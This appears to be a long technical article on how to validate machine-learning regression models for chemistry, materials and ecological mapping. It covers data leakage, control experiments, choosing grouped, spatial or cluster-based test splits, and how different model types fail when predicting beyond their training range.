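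The most striking results came from predicting whether a material was in the top 10%. For the heat stability of metal–organic frameworks, the model that used the guesses was right for 90.1% of materials, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary model. For the efficiency of solar cells, the figures were 90.0% and 89.9%. But answering "no" for every material would be right about 90% of the time. Jablonka's baseline instead answered "yes" at random for about 10% of the materials, which is right only 82% of the time and so is much easier to beat. Jablonka acknowledges that the effect is smaller or absent with other metrics, or when the model predicts the value itself. The moderate result for emitted colour is therefore the clearest evidence of a possible shortcut in regression.

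Even there, the ordinary model may not be relying on authorship. The authors are guessed from the chemical description, so they could stand for a family of molecules that really do emit similar colours. Jablonka concludes that a good score on such data doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference would matter once another group started making the same kind of molecule.

### Random numbers in place of chemistry

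A 2018 dispute concerned a shortcut created by the experiment's design. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) predicted the yield of a reaction that chemists often use to make drugs. They used a robot to run every combination of 15 starting materials, 4 catalyst ligands, 3 bases and 23 additives that might interfere with the reaction. They described each reaction with 120 calculated chemical properties and trained a random forest on a random 70% of the data. On the other 30%, R² was 0.92 and the RMSE was 7.8 percentage points.

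In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) replaced the chemical properties with random numbers. They concluded that the study's design couldn't distinguish models trained on chemistry from models trained on random numbers. A small example with invented yields shows how a model can predict yields from random numbers.

| | Additive 1 | Additive 2 |
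|---|---|---|
| Starting material A | 80% | 50% |
| Starting material B | 60% | ? |

With starting material A, the yield is 30 points lower with additive 2 than with additive 1, so 30% is a reasonable guess for the missing yield. You can calculate this without knowing what additive 2 is. The model only needs inputs that distinguish the molecules, and random numbers do that just as well as chemical properties, provided each molecule always has the same ones. When researchers split a complete grid of combinations at random, every molecule in the test set also appears many times in the training data, and only the combinations are new.

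Ahneman and colleagues had also tested their model on eight additives that were not in its training data, and got an R² of 0.83 and an RMSE of 11.3 points. This is a harder test, because random numbers carry no information about a new additive. But the model still has the starting material, ligand and base as inputs, and can use them to predict the average yield they gave with other additives. An R² of 0.83 is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything about the chemistry of additives. In their reply, *Response to Comment* (2018), Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues made the necessary comparison, and reported that the model with chemical properties did significantly better out of sample than the models with random numbers.

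Three years later, the same laboratory published a more detailed test, *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). It left out one additive at a time, trained seven kinds of model on the rest, and compared them with two baselines: a random forest with random numbers as inputs, and the average yield of the same starting material, ligand and base with other additives.

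Only the random forest with chemical properties was significantly better than both baselines. Its improvement over random numbers was between 2% and 6%, which Żurański and colleagues consider too small to make the model more useful for prediction. Its RMSE also varied from 5 to 25 points between additives. In a second data set, with 740 reactions of 37 alcohols, they found no significant difference between any model and the baselines.

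The chemical properties did contain useful information, as Estrada and colleagues had argued, but a model could reach most of the original accuracy without it. The information also led Żurański and colleagues to a hypothesis about why some additives stop the reaction, and their experiments supported it.

### Five controls and what they miss

In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser argue more generally that researchers should run control experiments on their models, as they do in the laboratory. The following five controls are worth running in this order.

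Researchers can search for near-duplicates by finding the most similar training case for each test case and checking whether the error grows as the similarity falls. This detects copies and close relatives only if they score as similar on the chosen measure. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* reports major leakage in data sets split by protein sequence similarity, and recommends comparing three-dimensional structures instead. Graber and colleagues describe two proteins that share only 53% of their sequence but have identical binding pockets. The search also can't detect shortcuts or inputs that encode the answer.

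One check is to compare the model with a nearest-neighbour baseline, such as the average value for the five most similar training complexes. If the model barely beats this baseline, there is little evidence that it has learned more than a lookup provides. A strong baseline doesn't prove that the model itself works by lookup, and it isn't a problem if users' new cases will also have close relatives in the training data. A weak baseline is only mildly reassuring, because it may use the wrong measure of similarity.

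One check is to remove inputs that should matter. Affinity depends on both the ligand and the protein, so a model without the protein should do badly. Trained on all the data, GEMS without the protein had an RMSE of 1.424, better than either lookup. A model can therefore score well on that benchmark without any information about how the two molecules fit together.

With the filtered data, removing the protein raised the RMSE from 1.308 to 1.572. This shows that information about the protein improves the predictions. Graber and colleagues also take it as evidence that GEMS understands protein–ligand interactions, but GEMS could instead be recognising families of proteins that tend to bind their ligands tightly. A more specific test would compare how well the full model and the version without the protein rank different ligands for the same protein.

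Researchers can also replace an input with random numbers instead of deleting it. If each additive has its own fixed set of random numbers, the numbers still distinguish the additives but contain no information about their chemistry. Comparing the original model with both altered versions separates the benefit of identifying each molecule from the benefit of including its properties. When Żurański and colleagues replaced the properties of one component at a time, only those of the additive mattered much, which makes sense because the additive was the only component that was new in each test. Replacing a single property had little effect, partly because other properties carried similar information, so a small effect doesn't prove that a property is irrelevant.

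Researchers can **shuffle the labels** by randomly reassigning the actual values among the compounds, then repeat the whole procedure, including preprocessing and feature selection. R² should average about 0 or less. A clearly positive average means the procedure leaks the answers. In the example with 10,000 random numbers per compound, R² would still be about 0.5 after shuffling. If researchers shuffled the values only after choosing the ten inputs, R² would drop to about 0 or less and they would miss the leak.

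Ordinary shuffling can't detect duplicates, because the two copies of a compound usually receive different values, so memorising one no longer helps predict the other. It also misses shortcuts and inputs that encode the answer, because it breaks their connection with the actual values. A modified version can detect leakage from repeated measurements. In the hardness example, researchers would swap values between bars but keep each bar's five readings together. If the model still predicts well, it must be identifying individual bars.

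Any step that combines information from several compounds, such as filling in missing values, scaling, selecting inputs or choosing the model's settings, should be done within each fold using only its training compounds. This prevents information about the test compounds from leaking into the model, and comparing the new score with the old one shows how much the leaks mattered. Steps that treat each compound separately, such as calculating its molecular weight, can come before the split.

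Żurański and colleagues built a separate model for each molecule they left out, so different folds could select different inputs. But even with perfect preprocessing, the test points aren't independent of the training data if readings from the same bar are in both the training and test sets. A grouped split prevents this by keeping related data points in the same set.

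## Choosing a split that matches the claim

The test data should relate to the training data in the same way that future cases will. Testing a claim about new steel bars therefore requires a split grouped by bar, but a random split is enough for a claim about further readings from the same bars.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, state this rule as a comparison of two averages. They describe each prediction by its inputs, x, and its difficulty, d, which could be the distance to the nearest training point. With L for the loss, such as the squared error,

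error in use = average of L(x, d) over the future cases

test error = average of L(x, d) over the test cases

The test error matches the error on future cases if both sets of cases have the same mixture of x and d. Easier test cases make the test error too low and harder ones make it too high, so a stricter split is not always better.

### Seven common splits

| Split | Procedure | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
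|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assign each case to a fold by chance. | Accuracy on new cases that arise in the same way as the data | Too optimistic if future cases have fewer close relatives in the training data |
| By object or source | Keep all records from one bar, patient or laboratory together. | Accuracy on new bars, patients or laboratories | Different groups can still be near-copies of each other. |
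| Leave-one-cluster-out | Let an algorithm group cases with similar inputs, then hold out one cluster at a time. | Accuracy on a new family of cases | The result depends on the inputs and the number of clusters. |
| Molecular scaffold | Keep molecules with the same framework of rings together. | Accuracy on new molecular frameworks | Frameworks that differ by one atom count as different. |
| Time | Train on data from before a date and test on later data. | Accuracy on the next period's cases | One cut-off date tests only one period. |
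| Spatial blocks | Divide the map into blocks and hold out one at a time. | Accuracy in regions without measurements | Too pessimistic for filling small gaps between measurements |
| Extreme values | Sort the cases by actual value and hold out the highest or lowest. | Accuracy beyond the known range | The test values often cover a narrow range, which lowers R². |

Splitting the data by one label can leave the training and test sets connected through another. If researchers hold out whole steel bars but every bar comes from the same foundry, the score doesn't show how well the model predicts for steel from other foundries. When each data point describes a pair, researchers also have to decide which member of the pair, or both, should be new in the test set. A model of binding affinity may have to handle a new ligand with a known protein, a known ligand with a new protein, or a new ligand with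 a new protein, and each case needs a different test.

Chemists find a molecule's scaffold by removing its side chains, which leaves the rings and the chains that link them. Aspirin and toluene both reduce to a benzene ring, so a scaffold split puts them in the same set although they have little else in common. Replacing one carbon atom in the ring with nitrogen creates a new scaffold, so two almost identical drugs can end up in different sets.

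A time split usually gives a realistic mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, because the later data are the cases people went on to measure. This makes it a good test of how the model will perform over the next year of the same project, but the mixture can change if the project changes.

To test predictions of extreme values, *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) uses the 651 superconductors with the highest critical temperatures, the top 5% of its data. (For a superconductor, the critical temperature is the one below which it loses all electrical resistance.)

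### Leaving out one cluster at a time

*Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) introduced leave-one-cluster-out testing to materials science. Many superconductors are slight variations on a few parent compounds. The best-known family is the cuprates, which contain copper and oxygen and often have high critical temperatures. With a random split, almost every cuprate in the test set has a close relative in the training set, so the model can do well by predicting a value close to that relative's. Someone hoping to discover another such family needs to know how well the model would have predicted cuprates if it had been trained without any.

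Their procedure first puts the inputs on a common scale. The k-means algorithm then groups materials with similar inputs into k clusters, and the model predicts each cluster after training on the others. Meredig and colleagues repeated this for every k from 2 to 10 and took the median score. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values (not R²), first with ordinary cross-validation and then with whole clusters left out.

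| Target | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature of superconductors (log) | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.30 |
| Performance of thermoelectric materials (log) | 0.52 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.05 | 0.98 → −0.41 |

With ordinary cross-validation, the random forest was the best model for all three targets. When whole clusters were left out of training, copying the nearest neighbour's value worked better for superconductors. A model trained without cuprates predicted that yttrium barium copper oxide, an exceptionally good superconductor, would be a below-average one. Meredig and colleagues concluded that such models are more useful for choosing the next experiment in a series than for picking the best candidates from a long list in one step. Several of them worked at Citrine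 Informatics, a materials software company. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Citrine Informatics*, report that the company still uses the test in its commercial platform.

A model can produce a negative correlation, like the −0.41 for steel, without having learned a relationship backwards. Suppose that the data form two clusters, with actual values around 2 and around 8, and that a model ignores its inputs and always predicts the training mean. When each cluster is left out in turn, the model predicts about 8 for the cluster at 2, and about 2 for the cluster at 8. Pooling the two clusters gives a correlation close to −1, and squaring it gives an r² close to 1, even though the model has learned nothing. Calculating R² from the errors is therefore especially important when groups are left out.

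The number of clusters, k, can change the result greatly. Meredig and colleagues created artificial data with three tight clusters and found that a random forest's median correlation across values of k was 0.97. But the standard deviation was 0.81, because the score fell sharply at k = 3, where each held-out cluster was one of the real ones. With a larger k, the algorithm has to split real clusters, so a held-out piece usually has close neighbours in the training data. Authors should report the score for every k, because the median does not show the low score at k = 3, the only split that properly tested the model on a new family.

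### Increasingly strict splits

Clusters also make it hard to compare models. If the clusters come from each model's own inputs, models with different inputs face different tests. Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, avoid this by grouping crystals according to labels that don't depend on the model. Their software can hold out:

- a crystal structure, with all the measurements or calculations that belong to it
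- a composition, such as Fe₂O₃
- a chemical system, such as every compound of iron and oxygen alone
- a chemical element or a group of the periodic table
- a space group, which is a class of crystals with the same symmetry, or a broader symmetry class

They tried these splits with a random forest on three data sets. The largest contains 58,332 calculated work functions, the energies needed to remove an electron from a surface. The surfaces come from only 3,716 crystals, so a random split puts surfaces of the same crystal in both the training and test sets.

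| New to the model in each test | MAE (thousandths of an eV) | Increase over random split |
|---|---|---|
| Surface only (random split) | 94 | |
| Crystal structure, composition or chemical system | about 110 | 17% |
| Space group | 219 | 133% |
| Crystal system (a broader symmetry class) | 272 | 189% |

In the random split, the model had trained on other surfaces of most test crystals, yet removing that advantage raised the error by only 17%. Witman and Schindler suggest that the work function depends mainly on which elements are in the top layer, and the model can learn their effects from other compounds. Its inputs contain little information about how the atoms are arranged, which would explain why its predictions were much worse for new symmetries.

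Another data set has 1,670 energies for removing an atom from a crystal, calculated for 250 crystals. Here a random split understated the MAE for a new chemical system by about 30%. The model, a neural network that takes the crystal structure as input, predicted better for new space groups than for new elements, the reverse of the work-function model. The third data set gives the resistance to compression of 10,574 crystals, with one value per crystal, so even a random split puts no structure in both the training and test sets. Holding out space groups raised the error by 9% for a neural network and 18% for a random forest.

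No single ranking of splits from easy to hard therefore applies to every model. Running the whole series can show where a model starts to fail, but the main reported score should come from the split that matches the claim. Witman and Schindler also repeated the splits with less data. The work-function error for new chemical systems was still falling at the full data set size, whereas the error for new space groups had begun to level off. More data of the same kind would probably help with new chemical systems but not much with new space groups.

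### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists have argued the most about what a split should represent. They measure a variable at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to map it across a whole region.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on forest biomass, the mass of living trees above ground. Their data came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They averaged the inventory plots within one-kilometre squares and kept 28,225 squares with reliable data. A random forest predicted biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

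Biomass in this region is similar at places up to about 120 km apart. With a random split, nearly every test square has training squares close by. Ploton and colleagues compared ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with a spatial version, in which they divided the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | Reported R² | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
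| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial, 44 folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | | 82 |

The reported R² is the squared correlation. Compared with always predicting the training mean, which gives an error of 82 tonnes per hectare, the share of squared error that the model removes falls from about 0.53 to 0.11.

They also tested one square at a time after deleting all training squares within a given radius. The squared correlation was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only the squares' coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate variables were distinctive enough for a model to locate a square to within about 25 km. The original model had probably been identifying each square's area and returning the biomass of neighbouring squares.

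Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that a map's accuracy is its average error over every location on the map, including those close to a measurement. Researchers can estimate it by choosing test locations through probability sampling, which gives every location a known, nonzero chance of selection. With simple random sampling, the RMSE at the chosen locations estimates the RMSE of the map. Some of these locations will be close to training points, but in the same proportion as on the whole map, so researchers don't need to enforce a minimum distance between test and training points.

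They demonstrated this on part of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the exact RMSE of any new map. For each of three layouts of training locations, they drew 500 locations, fitted a random forest and estimated its error in several ways, repeating the whole process 500 times.

| Estimate of the map's RMSE | Regular grid or random locations | Clustered locations |
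|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of the map | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too low |
| Spatial cross-validation | Too high | Too high |

Deleting all training points within 350 km of each test point exaggerated the error most. Wadoux and colleagues attribute this to the loss of whole environments from the training data, which meant the model had to make predictions under conditions absent from that data. Ploton and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they deleted nearby squares, they discarded any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

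### What each side is estimating

Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over a particular map, given the measurements that exist. Spatial cross-validation estimates the error at places far from any measurement. An invented map shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that the RMSE is 50 tonnes per hectare within 20 km of a measured plot and 80 elsewhere, and that 30% of the map is within 20 km of a plot. The RMSE of the whole map is

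√(0.3 × 50² + 0.7 × 80²) = 72

If the plots are clustered, perhaps 95% of the test points in random cross-validation will have a training plot within 20 km. With an RMSE of 50 for those points and 80 for the rest, the overall estimate is √(0.95 × 50² + 0.05 × 80²), or 52, which is correct for more points like those already measured. A spatial split that removes every nearby plot gives 80, which is correct for a region without plots. Neither estimate is correct for the whole map, because its mix of near and far points differs from that of both test sets.

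The African inventories were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random cross-validation too optimistic for this kind of layout. The score of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole African map, and 0.14 is probably too low for the parts near an inventory. Ploton and colleagues were right that their model had little predictive power far from the plots, but wrong to call random cross-validation "inherently invalid" for spatial data, because it works well when the measurements are spread evenly or at random over the area to be mapped.

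Testing a model on a new random sample from across central Africa would show how well it predicts there, but collecting that sample would be expensive. Random sampling is often more practical in chemistry, where researchers can measure a random sample of the compounds they plan to screen.

### Matching the test to the prediction

When researchers can't get a new sample, they can choose folds that imitate the prediction task. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for maps. The method calculates how far each location on the map is from its nearest training point. It then tries many ways of grouping the training points into folds, and for each one calculates how far each held-out point is from the nearest point in the other folds. It chooses the grouping whose distances are distributed most like those on the map. If the training points aren't clustered,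 it uses random folds.

The first test of the method used an artificial variable on a map of Spain and Portugal, with 100 training points in five layouts. The method's error estimates were reasonably accurate in all five, whereas random folds failed for clustered points and spatial folds usually exaggerated the error. In a second test, on a biomass map of Europe, the method's estimates were still too optimistic for strongly clustered points.

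Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with two more layouts, including one with all the training points outside the area to be mapped. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for every other layout. For this one, random, spatial and matched folds all gave estimates that were too optimistic, because no split of the existing data could reproduce conditions that were missing from it. They recommend restricting both the map and its stated accuracy to places whose inputs resemble the training data.

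Distance is only one of the ways in which test cases and future cases can differ. Brenning and Suesse studied nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, at 503 monitoring stations in Germany. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is also harder to predict. Instead of changing the folds, they gave each test error a weight:

estimated error in use = Σ wᵢLᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

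They chose the weights so that the test cases matched the whole country in population density, terrain and distance to the nearest station. In the invented forest map, this would mean giving the near points a total weight of 0.3 and the far points 0.7.

The weighted RMSE was typically 15–35% lower than the other estimates, so ordinary cross-validation had apparently overestimated the error. Most of Germany is further from a station than the stations are from each other, which should make predictions harder, but the lower variability of rural pollution outweighed this. Nobody knows the true error for the whole country, so the German data can't confirm the weighted figure. In Brenning and Suesse's simulations, where the true error was known, weighting by both distance and environment was nearly unbiased for random, clustered and environmentally biased samples. Matching distances alone didn't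 remove the bias when the sample over-represented one kind of environment.

Weighting reduces precision. Because a few rural stations had to represent most of the country, the effective sample size was only 63 stations. Weights also can't make up for missing cases. If a data set has no amides, reweighting its alcohols and acids won't show how well the model predicts amides.

### Tuning inside the training folds

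Nested cross-validation keeps tuning separate from the final scoring, but if the outer folds are strict, the inner folds need to be equally strict. Suppose a researcher wants to predict melting points for new chemical families and has 24 candidate settings for the model. If the five outer folds consist of whole families, the five inner folds used to choose the settings should also keep each family together. With one refit for each outer fold, this takes 5 × (24 × 5 + 1), or 605, model fits. With random inner folds, the researcher would tend to choose settings that work well when the training data include close relatives, which a new family doesn't have. The affinity models in the previous section had this problem, since the version that scored better on the ordinary validation set did worse on all three leak-free test sets.

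Tuning large models this way can take too much computation. Witman and Schindler note that trying ten values for each of two settings would multiply the number of fits by 100, so they kept the settings from earlier work. For the work functions, those settings had been chosen using a random split of the same data, which included the groups later held out. Their strict scores may therefore be slightly optimistic, although settings chosen for a strict split might also have worked better. When there are enough data, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer prefer to set aside one test set by the same rule as the folds and tune by cross-validation on the rest, which takes less computation.

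### How many groups to use

With two folds, each model trains on only about half the data, so its error is usually higher than that of the final model. With many small folds, related cases are more likely to be split between the training and test sets. For maps, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues recommend at least ten folds if the training points are spread evenly or at random, and four or five if they are strongly clustered.

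If the folds are natural groups, such as chemical families, the precision of the average error depends more on the number of families than on the number of compounds. Suppose a model's MAE is 20, 25, 30, 35 and 70 °C on five families. The average is 36 °C, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 61 °C, even if each family contains a thousand compounds. This interval assumes that the five families and future ones are like random samples from the same population, which is doubtful if researchers studied the easiest families first.

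Very large and very small groups also cause problems. If 90% of the compounds contain oxygen, holding them out leaves only 10% to train on. In some tests, Witman and Schindler held out only groups that made up 5% to 40% of the data. This is sensible, but authors should list the groups they leave out of the test, because the average score doesn't cover them.

### Reporting every fold

An average can hide very different results. In this invented example, a model predicts melting points for three chemical families, with each family left out of training in turn.

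| Family left out | Compounds | Standard deviation of actual values (°C) | Mean error (°C) | RMSE (°C) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohols | 120 | 90 | +2 | 30 | 0.89 |
| Acids | 80 | 33 | −3 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Amides | 60 | 70 | −40 | 50 | 0.49 |

The average R² of 0.52 describes none of these families. The model is as accurate for acids as for alcohols. R² is lower for the acids only because their melting points vary less, so a table with only R² would wrongly suggest that the model is weakest on acids. Its real weakness is the amides, whose melting points it predicts 40 °C too low on average. Without that offset, their RMSE would be √(50² − 40²), or 30 °C, the same as for the others. A chemist could correct most of the offset by measuring ten amides, which would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 9 °C.

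Authors also have to decide how to combine errors across folds. Pooling all the errors gives each compound equal weight, which suits a claim about new compounds if they will come from the same families in similar proportions. Averaging the RMSE over families gives each family equal weight, which better suits a claim about new families. For matched spatial folds, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues recommend pooling, because the folds can differ in size and only the full set matches the distances on the map.

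The median and worst-fold errors are also worth reporting. When Witman and Schindler held out one element at a time in the compression data, the average error was notably higher than with the ordinary split, but the median was similar, because the model failed badly on a few elements and did about as well as usual on the rest.

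## What happens beyond the range of the training data

A model's error usually rises when a split leaves nothing similar to the test cases in the training data. How much it rises depends partly on how the model predicts where it has no data, and two models with nearly identical scores on a random split can give very different predictions there.

### How each kind of model continues

Suppose that y = 2x and the training data are the ten points with x from 1 to 10, so y runs from 2 to 20. For any x above 10, a nearest-neighbour model predicts 20, the y value at x = 10.

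| x | Actual | Nearest neighbour | Error | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 20 | −4 | 24 |
| 14 | 28 | 20 | −8 | 28 |
| 16 | 32 | 20 | −12 | 32 |

The nearest-neighbour model's squared errors add up to 224, and the squared deviations from the mean of 28 add up to only 32, so R² is 1 − 224/32, or −6. If the test set also includes ten points inside the range, with actual values of 2, 4 and so on up to 20, and the model predicts them all exactly, the squared errors still add up to 224. But the squared deviations rise to 1,029, and R² becomes 0.78. A parity plot would show the problem as three points in a horizontal row at the right-hand end. A reader who saw only the R² of 0.78 would probably think the model was fairly good everywhere.

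Random forests have the same limit. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of training cases and returns their average value, and the forest averages the trees. An average always lies within the range of the numbers in it, so a random forest can't predict anything above the training maximum or below the minimum. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) demonstrates this with y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most about 6. In the hardest test, the inputs lie between 1.3 and 2, which puts y between 7.8 and 12. A tree model that can't go above 6 must be wrong by at least 1.8 on every test point, and by nearly 4 on average. A variant of the model that adds a Gaussian process, a method that fits smooth curves, had a much lower error.

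Boosted trees are less restricted because they add the predictions of many trees instead of averaging them. Suppose a molecule has a value of 0 with neither of two chemical groups and 1 with either alone. If the training data contain no molecule with both groups, boosted trees can add the two effects and predict 2, whereas a random forest can't predict more than 1. But each tree's prediction stays constant beyond its outermost split, so boosted trees trained on y = 2x would also level off near 20.

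A linear model continues the line, which is correct in this example only because the true relationship continues too. If y levelled off at 20, the nearest-neighbour model would be exactly right and the linear model would be wrong by 4, 8 and 12. The ten training points fit both possibilities equally well. Engelke and colleagues describe methods with mathematical guarantees outside the data, but the guarantees depend on assumptions about the shape of the relationship and the noise. One method controls the relative error only up to a distance beyond the data that depends on the sample size.

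How a neural network extrapolates depends on its architecture. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The resulting function is made of straight pieces, so far enough from the training data it continues in a straight line, though the slope may bear little relation to the true one. If the last hidden units level off, the network's predictions do too. For molecules, a network that adds up a contribution from each atom can make predictions that grow with the molecule's size, while one that averages over the atoms loses information about the molecule's size unless another input supplies it.

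Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, trained a network to predict molecular weight, which is exactly the sum of the masses of a molecule's atoms. The training molecules weighed 160 to 600 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), and the test molecules weighed 600 to 700. On the test molecules, R² was −0.05 and the RMSE was 29.5 daltons.

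This error is less than 5% of the weight of any test molecule, although Fan and colleagues call it "catastrophically high". A model that always predicted 600 would have had an RMSE of about 58, so the network had extrapolated to some extent beyond its training range. R² was below zero partly because the test weights covered a narrow range.

They then trained the network with a penalty that applied whenever swapping an atom of one element for an atom of another did not change the prediction by the difference in their masses. The RMSE fell to 0.007 daltons. An ordinary linear regression on the number of atoms of each element would have been just as accurate, because the true relationship is linear in those numbers.

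Chemists have no such exact rules for most properties. Fan and colleagues trained models on compounds that melt below 231 °C and tested them on compounds that melt above that temperature. The RMSE was between 93 and 99 °C with or without approximate rules of the same kind.

### Alloys added to the Materials Project

The Materials Project is a large public database of calculated properties of materials. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) took models trained on its 2018 release and tested them on alloys that appeared only in the 2021 release. The models predicted formation energy in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

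Their main model was ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal by its atoms, bonds and bond angles. At the time it ranked first for this task on Matbench, a public benchmark. Its developers had trained it on 60,000 materials from the 2018 release. Li and colleagues also trained three simpler models on 90 numbers describing each material's composition and structure. One of these, a linear forest, fits a linear model and then fits a random forest to the remaining errors.

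The new test set contained 5,539 alloys made only from 34 metallic elements. The 2018 release already included 2,261 alloys of this kind.

| Model | RMSE, random test set | R², random test set | RMSE, new alloys | R², new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.052 | 0.999 | 0.747 | 0.194 |
| Boosted trees | 0.137 | 0.984 | 0.537 | 0.582 |
| Linear forest | 0.179 | 0.972 | 0.606 | 0.469 |
| Random forest | 0.165 | 0.977 | 0.879 | −0.119 |

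ALIGNN was by far the most accurate model on the random test set, but its RMSE was 14 times higher on the new alloys, where boosted trees and the linear forest were both more accurate. Its R² fell partly because the new alloys' values vary less, with a standard deviation that works out at about 0.83 eV, compared with roughly 1.07 eV for the random test set. With the larger spread, an RMSE of 0.747 would have given an R² of about 0.51, still far below 0.999.

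Most of the error came from alloys with high formation energies. ALIGNN did reasonably well below 0.5 eV, but it strongly underestimated the energies of many alloys above that level, by up to 3.5 eV. It predicted negative energies for some of them, which would wrongly suggest that they are stable relative to their elements.

The narrower range of the 2018 alloys does not seem to fully explain the underestimates. Those alloys reached only 1.6 eV, while the new ones reached 4.4 eV, but ALIGNN's underestimates began between 0.5 and 1 eV. The complete 2018 training data, which included many other materials, also reached 4.4 eV, so even the random forest could in principle have predicted nearly all the new values.

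Li and colleagues traced the failure to the alloys' structures instead. Most of the badly predicted alloys contained three elements and belonged to a single symmetry class, space group 71. Li and colleagues used UMAP, a method designed to keep similar materials close together, to map the 90 input numbers in two dimensions. The badly predicted alloys formed a cluster separate from the training alloys, and had strongly distorted crystal lattices and few neighbours around each atom.

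Having few training examples of a symmetry class wasn't enough to cause failure. The 2018 release had only four of these alloys in space group 38, but ALIGNN predicted the energies of 1,045 new ones reasonably well, even though those energies lay far outside the range of the original four. Li and colleagues could not explain why space group 71 was so much harder to predict.

The linear forest did better than the random forest because some of the inputs went far beyond their range in the 2018 alloys, and its linear part could extrapolate to those values. When Li and colleagues removed those inputs, the linear forest did only as well as the random forest. Both the linear forest and boosted trees also did about as badly as the random forest when they were trained only on the 2018 alloys, without the rest of the 2018 database.

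Adding a small amount of new data to the training set removed much of the error. Li and colleagues tested this with the random forest because it is much faster to retrain than ALIGNN. When they added 50 alloys from the island on the map, about 1% of the new alloys, the MAE fell from 0.38 to 0.13 eV. Adding 50 alloys chosen at random from all the new ones lowered it only to 0.27 eV, and reaching 0.13 eV that way took about five times as many alloys.

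Choosing the alloys with the most disagreement among the three simpler models worked slightly better than using the map. Neither method requires knowing the formation energies in advance, so researchers could use either to decide what to calculate next. However, the repair makes the island part of the training data and doesn't improve the model's ability to extrapolate to other structures. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether ALIGNN's accuracy would recover as quickly.

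### Holding out extreme molecules

The 2021 alloys differed from the earlier ones in both structure and energy. *BOOM* tests predictions of extreme property values more directly. It covers ten calculated properties of small organic molecules. For each property, its developers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of values and held out the molecules with the rarest values, about 10% of the data. For most properties, these are the highest and lowest values. The in-distribution test set was a random sample of the remaining molecules.

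None of the 15 models did well on all ten properties. The best overall was GotenNet, a neural network that uses the atoms' three-dimensional positions. Averaged over the properties, even its errors were about three times larger on the extreme molecules than on ordinary ones.

Models that failed usually produced an S-shaped parity plot, in which the points follow the diagonal in the middle and flatten at both ends, near the limits of the training values. Ordinary shrinkage towards the mean tilts the whole cloud of points instead. A model with an S-shaped plot can often identify a molecule as extreme, but can't predict how extreme it is. That may be enough to make a shortlist, but not to choose the best candidate from it. *BOOM* attributes the shape to shortcuts that work well inside the training range. A random forest would produce the same shape even without such shortcuts, because it can't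 predict values outside that range.

### R² over two tails

A model with an S-shaped plot can still have a high R² if the test set includes points beyond both ends of the training range. Suppose the model in the first example is also tested on three points below its training range.

| | Actual values | Prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tail | −10, −6, −2 | 2 for all three | −6 |
| Upper tail | 24, 28, 32 | 20 for all three | −6 |
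| Both tails together | all six | 2 or 20 | 0.75 |

The mean of the six actual values is 11, which is far from all of them. The squared deviations from it therefore add up to 1,798, compared with only 448 for the squared errors, which gives an R² of about 0.75. The squared correlation is even higher, at 0.96. Both scores are high mainly because the model separates low values from high ones, as with the two clusters described earlier.

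In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) trained a neural network called CGCNN on layered crystals with formation energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom, then tested it on crystals below and above that range. They report that its predictions clustered near the training range and failed to extend beyond it. Its R² was still 0.914, probably because of the same effect, since the formation energies of the two test groups were at least 1.8 eV per atom apart. The RMSE was 0.378 eV per atom, six times the 0.063 it achieved with a random split.

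To avoid this problem, *BOOM* calculates R² separately in the lower and upper tails and averages the two to get "binned R²". In the example with six points, this would give −6 instead of 0.75.

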